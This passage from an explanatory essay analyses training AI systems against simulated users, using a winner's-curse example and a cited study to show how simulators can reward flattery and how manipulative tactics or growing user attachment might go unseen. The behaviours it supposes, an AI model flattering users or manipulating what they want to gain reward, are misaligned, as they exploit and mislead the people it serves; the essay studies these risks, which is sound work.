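Choosing the policy that scores best in a simulator tends to select one that the simulator overrates. Suppose a company tests 1,000 policies in a simulator. Their real effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If both are normally distributed and independent, the winning policy will appear to be about 3.6 points better than average but will really be about 0.7 points better, because most of its apparent advantage comes from the simulator's errors.

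The assistant that gained 20 points with its role-playing partner and nothing detectable with people probably learned many such quirks. A manipulative policy could fail in the same way. If simulated users stay polite and never leave, a system could learn to show them weeks of unwelcome content to earn a later reward, but real people would close the app before then. In such cases, the difference between simulated and real users protects people from the manipulation, but not from the unwelcome content they would see before leaving if the company released the system.

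But the winning policy in the example still has a real advantage of 0.7 points. The winning policy's advantage would be about 1.1 points if the simulator's errors were halved, and 1.6 if the simulator were perfect. More realistic simulators therefore make it easier to find policies that work on people, whether by giving better help or by changing what people want.

Tactics are most likely to transfer to real users if they depend on something the simulator has learned from real people. Many real users like agreement and praise, so a simulator fitted to their conversations may also reward flattery. Suh and colleagues trained assistants on simulated conversations of at most five exchanges, and the assistants improved for real users. A flattering reply can be rewarded within a single exchange. A tactic that takes a month to work is less likely to transfer, because the simulator would need to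 have learned how people change over that month.

The gap can also hide harm. If simulated users never become attached to a chatbot, a system trained for pleasant conversations will appear to have no lasting effect on them, while real users may become more attached each week. The system wouldn't have learned to exploit this attachment, since doing so brought no reward in training, but it could learn to if the company continued training it on whether real users came back.
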